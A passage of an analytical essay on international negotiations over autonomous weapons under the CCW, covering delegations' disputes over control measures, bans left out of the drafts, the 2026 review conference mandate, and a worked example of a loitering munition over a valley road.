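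Singapore's delegate objected to a proposal that users should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. The delegate said that incoming threats reach an air defence within seconds, too quickly for a person to intervene meaningfully. That is plainly right for the ship in the earlier example, whose sailor had a second and a half to think, but it is much less persuasive for a munition that circles a road for an hour.

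The ICRC's position was more moderate than some of its critics suggest. Its delegate agreed that humanitarian law does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon, but said that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. This is compatible with Türkiye's insistence that the text does not require constant direct control. The two disagree about what follows for a user who does not have direct control.

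The ICRC wanted every listed measure to apply to every autonomous weapon, with details that vary from case to case. Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations and wanted states to choose among them according to context. Under Canada's approach, an army sending a munition over an uninhabited desert with a supervisor and a reliable link might decide that it did not need the ability to limit how long the munition searches. The ICRC would require that ability, but its delegate explained that users need not always exercise it, so the two approaches could lead to much the same attack. The difference matters more over a populated valley, where an army that had treated the ability as optional might have no way to shorten the search.

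Delegations also disagreed about which limits to list. The December text included the number of engagements, but by the final session the chair's text no longer did, and the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for it to be restored. The reference to the scale of an operation does not fully cover this limit, because a drone confined to one short road for half an hour could still destroy a whole convoy. Some delegations may have thought the two were duplicates.

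### Bans the drafts left out

Neither the July draft nor the December text prohibits autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC proposed adding a ban on developing or using weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The first part of this wording has the advantage of closely following a definition many states already accept, that of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

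Besides the difficulty of recognising a wounded or surrendering soldier, the ICRC cited the risk that police and other security forces might acquire such weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might obtain them too. A text limited to armed conflict can do little about either risk, which is one practical effect of narrowing the law to which the elements refer.

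The ICRC also asked states to restore a limit to targets that are military by nature. The December text had a looser limit, which restricted use to "military objects" inside a defined perimeter. A requisitioned bus could arguably count as a military object, but it is not military by nature. By July, the text no longer included even the looser limit.

Article 36 had asked for a ban on weapons that users cannot sufficiently understand and on weapons that target people. The surviving rule on effects covers part of what it wanted, because a user who does not know what triggers a weapon usually cannot anticipate its effects, unless there is nothing else nearby for it to hit. But the rule prohibits particular uses and would not stop such a weapon from being sold. The chair had deleted a paragraph that could have done more. The December version of that paragraph would have had states refrain from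 manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In den Bosch explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that already exist. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the deletion but would keep working with the text.

### States for and against a treaty

Support for negotiating binding rules grew quickly. In 2025, 42 states, including France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, declared the draft elements ready for negotiation, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. The United Kingdom did not join them. By August 2026 the number of states was above 70, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), and by early September it was 76, according to Human Rights Watch. Of these, 70 were among the 128 parties to the CCW, a majority.

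The CCW works by consensus, so opponents can block negotiations by withholding agreement, even if a majority of states wants them. The Express Tribune reported that Lex International, a Geneva group that funds policy work, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations, and Brazil, Ireland and Norway as leaders of the effort to start them.

They had different reasons for doing so. Russia, which regards existing law as sufficient, told a preparatory meeting in September that the group should remain a forum for discussion and that taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive, according to a United Nations transcript. The United States sounded more accommodating. Its delegate said on 3 September that the draft handled the distinction between prohibited and regulated weapons well and was a robust basis for moving forward. The United States still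 wanted the draft to state existing law accurately and to label clearly anything that was not law.

The distinction between law and good practice is useful because a soldier needs to know whether breaking a rule is unlawful or only unwise. But if states strike from a text every safeguard that is not already law, and also oppose new law, those safeguards are left out of both the text and the law.

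Türkiye gave the narrowest reading on the last day. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no legal obligations and that each "must" reflects only duties a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so on this reading the paragraph on legal reviews would not change its duties. Its delegate added that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, according to the United Nations transcript.

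Other states accepted the same text as a possible first draft of a treaty rather than a record of existing law. Austria told the September meeting that a few delegations had proposed last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, but that the result was a solid basis for a negotiating mandate. It argued that another mandate only to discuss the issue would settle nothing. China took a position between the two groups, supporting further development of rules within the CCW and a mandate that everyone could accept.

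### Two more years of work

In an October 2026 resolution of the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the UN General Assembly, 163 states called for the negotiation of an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the ICRC urging states to act on that call. The 163 states outnumber the CCW's members because every UN member can vote in the First Committee. Such a resolution shows what most governments want, but it cannot remove the CCW's consensus rule.

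The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva the next month, from 16 November until the early hours of the 21st. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch, which published *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), had asked for a one-year mandate.

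The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that states settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to the conference's Swiss president. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

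This is some progress, because the old mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument and the new one is to write the instrument itself. But the states that could not agree on the word "negotiate" will have to agree in 2028 on both the instrument's content and its legal force, and any of them can block agreement. The last week of the August session also suggests that reaching consensus may mean dropping provisions, since some that had survived until Thursday were gone by Friday night.

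Supporters could negotiate in another forum, as states did when they wrote the Mine Ban Treaty outside the CCW. They would no longer need Russian or American consent, so they could write stricter rules on predictability or on weapons that target people. But the main developers of such weapons might not sign, just as Russia, China and the United States stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty. Staying within the CCW keeps these states in the negotiations but lets them decide how much the text requires.

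### Limits outside the treaty talks

International conferences on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, offer another route. An expert commission advising them recommended in September 2025 that states build human responsibility into military AI from design to use, and never let AI authorise a nuclear strike. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, contrasts these ideas with the Trump administration's promise that the United States would dominate autonomous weapons, and is pessimistic about their chances.

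A company that supplies AI can also refuse certain uses, but an army can then find another seller, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Anthropic with OpenAI and others. A refusal would also have no effect on a munition whose manufacturer trains its own small recognition network. And a government would not want its weapons policy to depend on terms that a company could loosen or tighten without asking voters or parliament. Suppliers' limits may prevent some misuse while states negotiate, but they are a poor replacement for rules that bind the user.

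### The drafted rules over the valley road

Suppose the officer's army decides to follow the draft measures when it uses the valley munition, which recognises armoured vehicles with a learned target profile. Existing law already requires the officer to judge the attack and take feasible precautions. The measures would turn parts of that general duty into specific questions that somebody has to answer before launch.

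Under the December text, the army should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. The ICRC read the wording under discussion in the final session as requiring only that users be able to set such limits. At present a court might conclude afterwards that an hour's search was too long for a busy road, but no general rule requires a search to have a time limit. The officer would also need a basis for anticipating what the munition will do, which means knowing about the harvesters and whether any are likely to be out. If testers had never tried the munition on farm machinery, the officer could either confirm that no such machinery was near the road or decline to launch.

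The rule on mission parameters matters most for a weapon that can adjust itself. Suppose the munition finds nothing in the first half hour and lowers its matching threshold from 0.9 to 0.8, which raises its false-match rate on lorries from 1% to 3%. With 50 lorries an hour, the expected number of wrong strikes rises from 0.5 to 1.5 an hour. The December text would forbid a significant change to the mission parameters without human intervention, while the September draft used the word "material". Tripling the expected number of wrong strikes would surely count as such a change.

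But the officer might have approved any threshold between 0.8 and 0.95 beforehand. Türkiye reads paragraph 36(d) as permitting autonomous functions within parameters a person has already authorised, and gives self-protection and navigation as examples. If the same reasoning applied to targeting, the munition could lower its threshold without breaking the rule. The officer should then judge the whole attack as though the threshold were 0.8, because the munition could switch to it at any time. No provision in the December text says this. An officer who looked only at the test results for 0.9 would badly underestimate the danger.

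The December text is clearer than existing law about software updates made before launch. It calls for states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. A weapon whose retrained network now targets cement mixers would need a review even if its makers called it the same weapon, whereas under Article 36 of the Protocol, lawyers could still argue about whether it was new.

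The December text accepts either timely deactivation or a mechanism such as self-destruction as a way to stop the weapon. A munition that self-destructs after an hour would comply, even if nobody could call it off when a school bus appeared in the tenth minute. The older duty to take feasible precautions may still require the officer to use a weapon with a radio link, if one is available.

The drafts give the least guidance on the final check of the target. Sari argues that nobody can finish verifying a target when activating a weapon that has yet to find it. The December text requires a human assessment of the legal obligations, with particular regard to the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, but it doesn't say whether an assessment made before launch is enough. It usually would be for a ship's gun in open sea. But for a weapon over the valley, an assessment of armoured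 vehicles in general would not show that a particular one had stopped beside a clinic. The group that must turn the elements into an instrument by 2028 could settle this by specifying when a person has to look again. Until it does, the officer has to decide whether knowing the road is enough or whether someone must also see the vehicle.
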